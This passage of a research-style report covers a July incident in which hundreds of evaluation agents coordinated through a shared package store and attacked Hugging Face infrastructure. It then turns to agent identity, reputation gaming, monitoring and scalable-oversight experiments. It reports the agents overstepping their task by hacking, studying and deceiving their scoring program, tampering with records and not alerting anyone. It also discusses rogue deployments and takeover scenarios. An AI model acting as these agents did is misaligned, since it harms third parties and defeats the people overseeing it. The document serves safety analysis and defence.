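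Several safeguards were also missing. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. That was a reasonable purpose, but the tests also lacked the instructions, automated review of risky actions and chain-of-thought monitors that OpenAI used elsewhere. In later experiments with the same test, the instructions and software from its public products made agents less likely to attack infrastructure, by a factor of up to 100 or more. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach.

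Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough in a population this large. It would leave seven attackers instead of 700, and the main message board began with one agent asking for help. This comparison is rough because most of the 700 joined only after others had found a way in. With fewer agents looking, perhaps none would have found one.

### How the agents divided the work

The agent that asked for help had concluded that its task was impossible. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the main board. About ten hours after the board began, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget appeared. The first agent gave its notes to the newcomer, which became one of the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents it recruited also delegated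 work. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled, nine had received an assignment that traced back to the newcomer.

Some agents specialised in looking for weaknesses, others in searching for credentials, and a few in coordination. They set up mailboxes, assigned owners to shared files, and used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop one another from interfering. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began signing their messages cryptographically. They had sent 429 signed messages by 13 July.

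These conventions often worked badly. One agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, then treated their silence as consent. Others overwrote shared work or ignored requests to pause. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that a single agent could not have, even over a long run, but they could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

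A few agents struck explicit bargains, but most gave their discoveries away. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, and others pressured them to do so, for example by arguing that an agent that had already spoiled its chances had nothing to lose. The group pursued shared aims over several days, continuing after many of its members had stopped running. This behavior is much closer to the emergent agency that Hammond and colleagues described than anything they knew of in early 2025.

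### The few that refused

Most agents that were present when the intrusion began took part in it. Of 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined, though some may have done so only briefly. Most of the other 500 or so of the 1,200 agents were apparently not active on the board at the time, so it would be wrong to count that group as refusals.

Many agents noted in their chain of thought that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One wrote that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. A few left the group. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't."

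Other agents objected to particular tactics while tolerating the rest. One asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied. Wijk and colleagues think the agent that vetoed the email was probably involved in the intrusion itself.

No agent is known to have warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. They didn't, either because reporting wasn't part of the task or because they saw no way to reach anyone, and some raised the matter on the message board instead. The technology newsletter Platformer described the agents as having a near-total aversion to alerting people. "Aversion" may be too strong, since hardly any of them considered it. A clear reporting channel might have helped the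 few that did, but probably would have made no difference to the rest.

This is evidence against the idea that agents in a large population will check one another, but it is weak evidence, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on the same model and Drexler's argument depends on agents that differ.

### Answers or the scoring program?

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR and Redwood told Forlini that, within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. They said the agents then spent nearly all their effort on getting the automated scoring program to accept their answers as legitimately obtained, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

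To check this, Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it selected the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The two motives often overlapped, and the investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

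Their account still seems better for most of the attackers, since an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it. OpenAI's own blog post partly supports their account. In it, OpenAI names looking up solutions as a main cause of the incident, but also reports that most agents had the right answer and kept going because they expected the scoring program to reject it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the program checked only whether the answer was right, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

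The distinction matters because the scoring program was in effect an overseer. Studying the program in order to fool it is a step towards defeating oversight, while stealing answers is ordinary cheating. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions, but on a small scale and apparently to deceive the program rather than people. Neither investigation found more than weak or occasional signs of agents trying to evade human reviewers.

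### Other incidents and the risk of a takeover

The behaviour had precedents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on its models. Companies shared the other two anonymously. METR rates each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. The ratings depend on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent.

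Both elements were present in 25 cases, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. The July incident is consistent with that conclusion, because OpenAI had suitable monitors but wasn't running them on these tests. The list does not measure how common such behaviour is, because METR depends on what companies notice and choose to disclose.

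The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* includes a November 2025 report that a group linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to automate most of an espionage campaign. People were in charge of that campaign throughout, whereas OpenAI regards its own incident as the first known case of a collective of agents attacking without authorisation.

Before July, METR already expected worse incidents, and it was particularly concerned about "rogue deployments", in which agents keep running inside a company without its knowledge or control. In its catalogue, METR judged that agents were far from able to maintain one against a determined effort to shut it down. But METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) warned that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months.

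Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, compares the incident with the reward hacks of six months earlier, in which a single agent might alter the tests it had to pass. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, compared with those, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover (Cotra, 2026). She thinks the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. They could then bring newer models into the group, weaken the company's monitoring and gain influence as staff handed over more of their work. Control of the company could eventually lead to wider power if governments and armies had come to depend on its systems.

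One reader of the essay suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description for systems that were trying very hard to complete a task. Another listed ways AI could seize power and doubted that most would be available within six months, though Cotra's six months refers to a rogue deployment, not the takeover itself. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, but also an outlier that required a rare combination of circumstances. The combination may not be so rare, since Wijk and colleagues mention reports of other companies' agents improvising message boards.

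The events give each side some support. Agents evaded control for weeks at a leading AI company and obtained credentials for one of its security tools, without making much effort to hide from people. But they were trying to get a passing score, and neither investigation found evidence of a plan to outlast the test. When a large share of them stopped running at once early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, the attack quickly faded. Within a day of the alert on 19 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. It took until 29 July to find and shut down one last version of the model family.

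Cotra's "50%" is an impression rather than a measurement. Her argument depends on agents acquiring both the skill to keep running after their task is over and a reason to do so. She thinks one more jump in scale, cooperation and ambition could give them that reason. In some cases, the July agents did come to value the group's progress above their own scores, which is a small step in that direction, but the group was still only trying to pass the same test.

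### One owner and one infrastructure

This population was much simpler than an agent economy. It had one owner, and its members shared a package store, attempted the same kind of task and believed in the same imaginary obstacle. Agents with different principals would have less reason to help one another, so such a group might form less easily in an agent economy. OpenAI also held the transcripts and could end the runs, whereas nobody in an agent economy could do either for the whole group.

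The intrusion involved only two companies, but that was enough to cause delay. Hugging Face had locked out an attacker by 13 July and OpenAI had the attacker's transcripts, but by OpenAI's account nobody connected the transcripts to the intrusion until 20 July, when the companies compared their evidence. Two of the credentials that OpenAI found were ones Hugging Face had already replaced, and the address of OpenAI's package store appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. The comparison was possible because the agents' owner was a well-known company that came forward. If the owner had been anonymous, Hugging Face could still have blocked the agents from its own systems, but it would not have known whom to ask to stop them.

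## Identifying agents and the people answerable for them

Hugging Face learned who owned the agents that had attacked it because OpenAI came forward. Identifying agents is meant to make such discoveries routine, so that anyone an agent harms can find a person or company that has to answer for it. The basic step, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls "identity binding", is to verify the legal identity of a person or company and link it to an agent or to the agent's actions. A car's licence plate works in much the same way, since the police can use it to look up the owner even though it doesn't show the owner's name.

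*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations give their agents identities of their own. The others let agents share access keys (45.6%) or borrow an employee's credentials. When an agent borrows an employee's credentials, anyone reading the logs may be unable to tell which of them acted (South, 2025, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*).

### From a key pair to a responsible person

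Most proposals rely on digital signatures. The owner's software generates a key pair, which consists of two mathematically related numbers: a private key sk that stays secret and a public key pk that anyone may see. To sign a message m, the agent's software computes

s = Sign(sk, m)

and sends s along with the message. Anyone can then compute Verify(pk, m, s), which returns "true" only if s came from the matching private key and nobody has changed m since.

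A valid signature shows only that the sender holds a certain key, not who the sender is. Several agents in the July incident signed their messages so that their peers could tell them apart, but those signatures would not have led an outsider to OpenAI. For a signature to identify an agent's owner, the owner also has to register the public key with an organisation that has checked the owner's identity. The foundation behind the Legal Entity Identifier, a code that already identifies companies in financial transactions, has proposed a version for companies' agents (McConvey, 2026, *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*).

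Suppose a clinic has registered its public key under its legal name, and its manager wants fewer patients to miss appointments. The manager gives a scheduling agent a credential signed with the clinic's key. The credential names the agent's public key and allows it to read the week's appointments and contact patients until Friday. The scheduling agent creates a contact agent and signs a narrower credential for it, which allows it only to read names and phone numbers and send up to 400 reminders. The contact agent then hires another company's messaging agent and signs a credential that lets the messaging agent send one text to each of the 400 numbers by Wednesday.

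When the messaging agent submits a text to the phone company, it signs the text and attaches all three credentials. The phone company checks the text's signature against the public key in the messaging agent's credential. It then checks each credential against the key of the party that issued it: the contact agent for the messaging agent's credential, the scheduling agent for the contact agent's, and the clinic, whose key is in the registry, for the scheduling agent's. It also checks that no agent has granted permissions it lacks. If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the sets of actions allowed at the three levels of delegation, the chain is valid only if P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁. If the contact agent tried to pass on access to medical notes, which it never had, the clinic's system would reject the credential.

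Suppose the texts contain a link to a fake payment page. An investigator starts with the phone company's record of one text and follows the signatures back through the messaging, contact and scheduling agents to the clinic. If the messaging company has registered its agent's key too, the investigator has two companies to question, though neither is necessarily at fault. The contact agent may have picked up the link from a malicious web page, or someone at the messaging company may have added it. The investigator needs the agents' activity logs to find out, and the delegation chain shows whom to ask for them.

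*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) works through a case in which a user's agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make scam calls. The police find the user through links between the IDs of the parent agent and its sub-agents. The paper concedes that the police could probably trace the internet addresses instead, so in this case IDs mostly save time.

An agent can narrow a sub-agent's permissions in two ways. It can ask a central server for a weaker credential, which adds a delay but lets the server cancel the credential later. Or, with token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, it can add restrictions itself without contacting anyone. South regards cancelling these tokens as largely unsolved, because a principal who withdraws permission has no clear way to reach credentials that agents have already passed on. Limiting how many times each credential works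 would cap the damage. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that cryptography can stop permissions from growing, but that a model may choose the initial permissions. If the model grants too much, every later check will still succeed.

No standard in production use supported the whole procedure when Otsuka and colleagues surveyed the field in April 2026. Besides a common format for the chain, services lack a common vocabulary for permissions. A computer cannot test whether P₃ is a subset of P₂ if one company's "contact" and another's "send" have no agreed relationship. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a widely used login standard, would require services to validate the entire chain and every reduction in permissions. Delegation was still under discussion at a recent San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which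 sets many of the internet's technical standards, according to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

### What the standards of 2026 verify

Companies already use parts of this scheme, mainly inside a single firm or for online shopping. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) describes the competition among protocols as a land grab. The protocols check quite different things, so "verified agent" means little unless one knows which protocol was used.

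| Standard | What a successful check shows | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE, for programs inside a company | Which running program is making a request | What the program will do next |
| OAuth 2.0, for delegated access | A user gave this software certain permissions | Any further delegation to sub-agents |
| Model Context Protocol with OAuth 2.1 | The agent may connect to a server that offers tools | Whether the principal authorised each use of a tool |
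| Agent2Agent, with a signed "agent card" | Who published the agent's description, and that nobody has altered it | Whether the description is true |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard Agent Pay | The request is recent and comes from a registered agent | Whether the customer would want this purchase |
| Google AP2, Mastercard Verifiable Intent | What the customer authorised, and for which transaction | Whether the agent chose well within those limits |

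*Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, lists the checks that Cloudflare, a company that screens web traffic, runs for merchants under the Visa and Mastercard protocols for shopping agents. Cloudflare looks for a signature, fetches the agent's public key from a directory that Visa or Mastercard runs, and confirms that the signature has not expired. In the published example, a signature lasts one hour. Each request also carries a one-time number, and Cloudflare rejects any number it has seen recently because the request may be a copy of an earlier one. A tag shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. Cloudflare then reconstructs the signed text and verifies the signature.

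AP2 and Verifiable Intent record what a customer has authorised an agent to do. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys, Verifiable Intent puts the customer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction into one tamper-resistant record. In AP2, a signed "mandate" becomes final at checkout, when it records authorisation for a specific amount. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's technology chief, describes these mandates as a durable record of consent. In April 2026 the alliance began developing common standards from AP2 and Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

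Otsuka and colleagues conclude that current methods authenticate an agent's container but don't check what is inside it. A certificate or token can be genuine even if the model using it has misunderstood its task or followed an attacker's instructions. In the July incident, agents built their first message board with credentials that OpenAI had legitimately given them, so a stricter identity check would not have stopped them.

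### Reputation records

A stable identity lets other people record how an agent has behaved. Chan and colleagues propose IDs that would link to an agent's past incidents, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance history. The blockchain standard ERC-8004 also provides for reputation records, though most of the "agents" registered under it turned out to be placeholders or templates. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists reputation, identity and proof of authorisation among the things a market needs before agents can trade with strangers.

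These records are easy to game if creating identities takes little money or effort. Suppose 20 real customers each give an agent one star out of five. If its owner creates 180 false customers that each give five stars, the average rises to (20 × 1 + 180 × 5) / 200 = 4.6. A marketplace could accept ratings only from customers that have paid, but the owner can pay itself through the false customers and lose only the transaction fees. The marketplace would do better to count all ratings from one verified owner as a single rating, which requires it to know who owns the customers.

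An owner can also abandon a bad record and start again under a new name. A marketplace can discourage this by requiring a bond that the owner forfeits for misconduct, or by trusting newcomers less, though that also hurts honest newcomers. A patient owner could instead build a good record on small sales and then cheat on a large one. If an agent earns $5 on each of 1,000 honest sales, one theft of $50,000 brings in ten times as much as all of them combined. Marketplaces therefore need to limit the size of the transactions that a good record allows.

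Even an accurate record of an agent's behavior may no longer apply, because the owner can replace the model or rewrite its instructions overnight and keep the name. Records attached to owners would stay relevant for longer, but a company with 10,000 agents might have a good average record while a few of those agents do serious harm.

Certificates from outside experts can be unreliable. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies and often didn't check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because the worst sites had the most to gain from being certified.

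### Senator Warner's registry

The most developed proposal for a public registry in the United States is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) presents the bill as a measure for competition and consumer trust. The bill would require large online platforms to let agents act on users' behalf. The June draft applied to platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

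In return, the companies that provide agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), certify that they meet duties of loyalty, privacy and security, and keep auditable records of what their agents do. The FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity and registration. According to an earlier summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), agents would also have to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation.

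The bill has not become law. An analysis by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), described it as pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. The analysis cites the outside investigation of the July attack, published on 26 August. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Warner would then have to reintroduce it.

The registry would be of limited use for tracing agents. It would list providers, so finding the user behind an agent would depend on the provider's records. The bill covers consumer agents and would probably not apply to a laboratory's internal tests, such as the ones behind the July attack. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that it does not cover agents that operate a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. The bill creates a separate way for registered agents to access platforms, which is useful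 to honest providers, but an attacker has little reason to use it.

### One owner with many agents, and many agents with one key

Generating a key pair costs almost nothing, so one person can create a thousand and pose as a thousand independent customers, voters or sellers. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by using false accounts to stream music he had generated with AI.

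Identity binding lets others add up what all of one owner's agents do, though it doesn't prevent anyone from running a thousand of them. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the US commodities regulator already collects personal information about traders above a certain size so that it can combine their activity across accounts and brokers. The same method could expose a group of agents that each stay just below a reporting limit. This may be the most important use of identification in a large population, but it fails if the owner can register through shell companies or buy other people's identities.

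Copying causes the opposite problem, in which many agents appear to be one. If an owner copies an agent with its private key, the original and the copy produce equally valid signatures. Otsuka and colleagues think nobody can enforce one identity per running agent without tying the key to a particular piece of hardware. Chan, Kolt and colleagues would instead identify each instance and link it to its predecessors. A saved and reloaded conversation would keep its ID, while a version that branches off would get a new ID linked to the old one. A user can defeat this by pasting the old conversation into a new session. Detecting that would require the AI company to compare users' private inputs.

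Stolen credentials are more dangerous than missing ones because they point to an innocent person. The July agents collected hundreds of stored secrets, and anything they did with those credentials could have looked like the rightful holders' work. Chan, Kolt and colleagues therefore warn investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. Someone without the money or expertise to show how the system failed could struggle to rebut a false accusation.

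When people run an open-weight model on their own hardware, no company is involved to issue IDs to its agents, so they can leave the agents unregistered. Honest users could still register if the process were easy. It could follow the example of Let's Encrypt, a free service that automated security certificates for websites. To find users who don't register, Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that cloud companies look for customers who appear to be running very large numbers of agents. This would miss small groups of agents and anyone with enough private hardware.

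### The cost to privacy

An agent that books someone's travel, orders their medicine and answers their messages leaves a detailed record of that person's life. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn that agents' activity may be easier to monitor than people's, because much of it passes through a few AI companies. Governments could demand the records, and businesses could track an agent's ID across sites, as they track browsers with cookies. Criminals could use leaked records to find agents with access to large accounts. Reduced anonymity could also endanger people in hiding and deter whistleblowers.

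A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only for good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Zero-knowledge proofs offer stronger protection. These cryptographic methods let an agent prove, for example, that a verified person is answerable for it without revealing who that person is. Otsuka and colleagues note that the proofs can also prevent services from recognising the same agent on different occasions.

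That protection conflicts with much of what identification is for. If services can't tell that two visits came from the same agent, they can't build a reputation record or notice that one owner runs a thousand accounts. A compromise would keep ordinary activity unlinkable and require traceable IDs for a few dangerous actions. Chan, Kolt and colleagues likewise think IDs are most warranted for large financial transactions and for contacting people.

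### Cooperative and hostile agents

Identification works best when the agent's owner wants it to work. If an agent malfunctions and floods several websites with requests, each site's operator sees only part of the problem. If the agent has a common ID, all the operators can report it to the company that runs it, which can recognise the pattern and revoke the agent's credentials or shut it down. Somebody still has to notice the harm, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature.

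Agents may not identify their owner even when the owner would want them to. OpenAI would presumably have wanted Hugging Face to call as soon as the intrusion began, but agents already breaking rules may not attach an ID to their requests. The owner's network equipment could add the ID instead, where the agents can't interfere. This would have helped in July only if the agents' internet traffic had passed through that equipment.

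Hostile owners will not register, or will register under a false name. The main way to counter them is to refuse service to agents without a valid ID. This works best where an agent needs something from a regulated business, such as a bank transfer, a phone line or a large amount of computing power. Gong observes that a software agent cannot simply appear as a counterparty in traditional finance, because banks must verify their customers' identities. Cryptocurrency systems already let software hold and move money without such checks, so hostile agents that banks refuse may use those systems instead.

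A service also has to recognise when a visitor is an agent. In early 2025, Chan, Wei and colleagues considered whether services could attract agents to separate channels by offering faster access, and warned that the opportunity might be brief because agents could soon learn to use ordinary websites. South now counts agents that operate a browser among the hardest to govern, since they bypass the controls built for software. Puzzles meant to distinguish people from machines are unreliable. A website that wants to exclude unidentified agents may therefore have to ask its human visitors to prove they are human, which extends the loss of privacy to people who don't use agents.

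Chan, Kolt and colleagues prefer a milder rule for most services, which would slow unidentified agents down but not block them. This limits how much damage one agent can do in a given time, though an owner with a thousand agents can partly offset the lower speed. Neither rule does much to stop agents that break in. The July agents exploited vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems, so requiring its customers to identify themselves would probably not have stopped them.

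## Automated monitoring of agents and their interactions

An agent's ID is useful only after someone has noticed a problem. People can't review everything that a thousand agents do, so companies run automated monitors that read agents' actions or reasoning and flag what looks dangerous. Most monitors examine one agent at a time. A population also needs monitors that track interactions between agents, because a pattern across agents can be dangerous even if each agent's own record looks ordinary.

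### What a monitor can read in a single agent

Tool calls show what an agent asked its software to do, including requests that failed. Records of actions show what changed, such as a deleted file or a completed payment. The chain of thought may show why the agent acted. For example, an agent that opens a file of passwords could be repairing a login fault or collecting credentials, and its tool calls might be identical in both cases.

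OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes monitors that use all of this evidence. They search for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards, and they examine sequences of activity as well as single steps. For example, an agent that reads a customer list and immediately uploads a file may be leaking the list, even though each step is routine on its own.

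Reasoning was especially informative in July, when agents that tried to deceive the automated scoring program wrote about it openly in their chain of thought. Developers can't count on this, because a model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its behaviour. Rewarding a model for reasoning that doesn't set off the monitor may also train it to produce reasoning that only looks harmless.

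Monitors can check an action before it happens or afterwards. Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks any tool call that needs special permissions, then blocks it or asks the user. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates blocking measures from "asynchronous" monitoring, which does not delay the agent. Blocking can prevent harm, but it slows the agent down, and the monitor has to judge each step without knowing what comes next. A later check can consider the whole sequence of actions, but it may come too late to prevent harm.

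### What shows up only in a population

In their paper on patchwork AGI, Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring a whole market for warning signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group capturing an unusual share of resources, and changes in how fast agents create new tools or new agents.

Message volume is the easiest of these to measure, but it is also the hardest to interpret, since a sudden rise could come from a feedback loop or from an ordinary increase in work. The creation of new agents is more informative. If each agent starts an average of 0.9 others before it finishes, a group of 100 shrinks to about 35 after ten generations. At an average of 1.2, it grows to about 620. A monitor that tracks this average can warn of runaway growth while the group is still small.

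Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, H = Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is each holder's share of a resource. If 100 agents each use 1% of a company's computing power, H is 0.01. If 40 of them pool their shares and are counted as one holder, H rises to 0.4² + 60 × 0.01² ≈ 0.17, although no single agent's share has changed. The index is therefore useful only if the monitor knows which agents are acting together.

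Graph analysis can help to find groups of agents that interact unusually often. Each agent is a point, and each exchange adds a line between two points. If agents i and j have kᵢ and kⱼ lines in a graph of M lines, roughly kᵢkⱼ/2M lines would connect them by chance. For two agents with 20 lines each in a graph of 1,000 lines, that is 0.2. If they have exchanged 12 messages, they have 60 times as many connections as expected by chance. Clustering programs search for groups whose members have more connections to each other than expected. Tomašev and colleagues would use such methods to find money moving in circles and supposedly independent sellers that fix prices together. Sellers that keep prices high without exchanging anything, as in Lee's experiments, would leave no lines in a graph of messages, so a monitor would have to compare their prices instead.

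A graph of direct messages would also have missed the July agents, because they communicated through a store for software packages. The graph has to include shared files and services as nodes. Even then, the connections alone would not have revealed the problem, because every agent had a legitimate connection to the store. The warning sign was agents leaving files there for no obvious reason. OpenAI dates the first known case to 20 April, 22 days before the first message. Any cluster of these agents would have been suspicious, because OpenAI meant them to work alone. In a fleet built for teamwork, or in a market, clusters are normal, and a monitor has to distinguish harmful ones from useful ones.

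### From raw log to alert

Suppose a company runs 1,000 coding agents. One of them, assigned to fix a failing test, searches a shared folder for a missing file, finds an access key that another agent left there, and tries it.

The harness copies each tool call, result and passage of reasoning to a separate log, along with the time, the agent's ID and the delegation chain. A simple filter then searches the log for access keys, outside addresses and changes to permissions. Most records are not examined further. In this case the filter finds an access key, so a language model reads the record together with the steps before and after it, and scores it for danger from 0 to 100. The model gives it 55 because the key might have been part of the task. The company's alert threshold is 70, so no alert is sent.

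If the monitoring ended there, nobody would learn about the key. But a population-level monitor finds that 11 agents with unrelated tasks have used it within an hour. It combines their records into a single case, which exceeds the limit, and sends the employee on duty an alert with the evidence attached.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its system finding worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so an hour could pass between detection and a pause. In July, agents took nearly 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. A pause after an hour would have prevented most of that, but it would prevent less of a faster attack.

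Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. The company then used similar stages to search about 481 million transcripts for further cases, as its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed these and found the four incidents that the company already knew about, but no others as serious.

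Finding all four is encouraging, but four incidents make a small test. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in 16. Anthropic's original scan had also missed one of the four. It covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out some in which the agent turned out to have internet access. One of those contained an incident from January, which Anthropic discovered only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. A better monitor would not have prevented this miss, because the mistake was in choosing which transcripts to check.

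### OpenAI's test with hindsight

OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. Before July, the company monitored the chain of thought in many of its largest training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the attack. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation.

OpenAI tested the monitors on the records of the incident. By its account, the system it had in place by late August would have detected the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because agents reopened their message board on the afternoon of 8 July, about two and a half days before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and their reasoning was often explicit.

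But OpenAI already knew what the monitors had to find, and during its investigation it had used what it learned to make them better at recognising the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. The result therefore shows little about how the monitors would have performed before the incident, or how they would handle a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet. It also doesn't measure false alarms, and a monitor that flagged every transcript would have caught the July agents too.

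Even paging staff promptly might not have prevented the breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. The retrospective test assumes that staff would have responded differently to a page in July.

A more convincing test would plant misbehaviour that the monitor's builders have not seen and measure how much of it the monitor catches. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work, as well as tripwires. A typical tripwire is a fake credential that no legitimate task needs, so almost any use of it deserves an alert, and the monitor does not have to guess what the agent intends.

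### METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic argued in its risk report that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The argument relied more on Anthropic's judgment that its models were "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that was both unknown and pervasive than on its safeguards. If the models did have such misalignment, Anthropic thought the safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to mitigate a catastrophe.

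In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

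Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change. The possibility of a veto would normally make reviewers less critical, so their criticism deserves some weight.

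If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are weak, that reassurance will end as models improve. The review also shows how little outsiders can learn from published evidence. Someone who had read only the public report would have rated the monitoring more highly than METR did.

### Can a weaker model oversee a stronger one?

A company that doesn't yet trust its newest model may prefer to monitor it with an older one that it knows better. The monitor is then less capable than the agent it watches. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much this matters. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to prevent a "Houdini" from getting away with something, and rated both sides with the Elo system from chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

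p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the two sides' ratings in that game. Equal ratings give the Guard 50%. A Guard that is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues proposed that skill in a game follows general ability in three phases. Below some level g₁, a model is too weak to play and extra ability makes no difference. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, skill rises in a straight line:

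E(g) = E(g₁) + α(g − g₁)

Above g₂ the model has mastered the game and stops improving, as adults do at noughts and crosses. The slope α measures how much a gain in general ability improves play in that game. Models that wrote programs to play a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

Oversight gets harder as AI progresses if α is larger for Houdinis than for Guards, and easier if α is smaller. The four main games differed in this respect.

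| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated Guard success, 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden killer through discussion and votes | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | The judge improves, the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector finds a fault deliberately hidden in a program | Attackers improve much faster | 10.0% |
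| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | The monitor improves, the AI barely changes | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks best, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

These estimates already assume "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a Guard is 400 points better at a game than a Houdini of equal general ability, but must oversee one whose greater ability cancels this advantage. With both slopes equal to 1, a single stage succeeds 50% of the time. With one model in between, each stage succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. Adding a second model raises the chance of success at each stage to 82% but lowers the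 overall chance to 56%, because all three stages must succeed.

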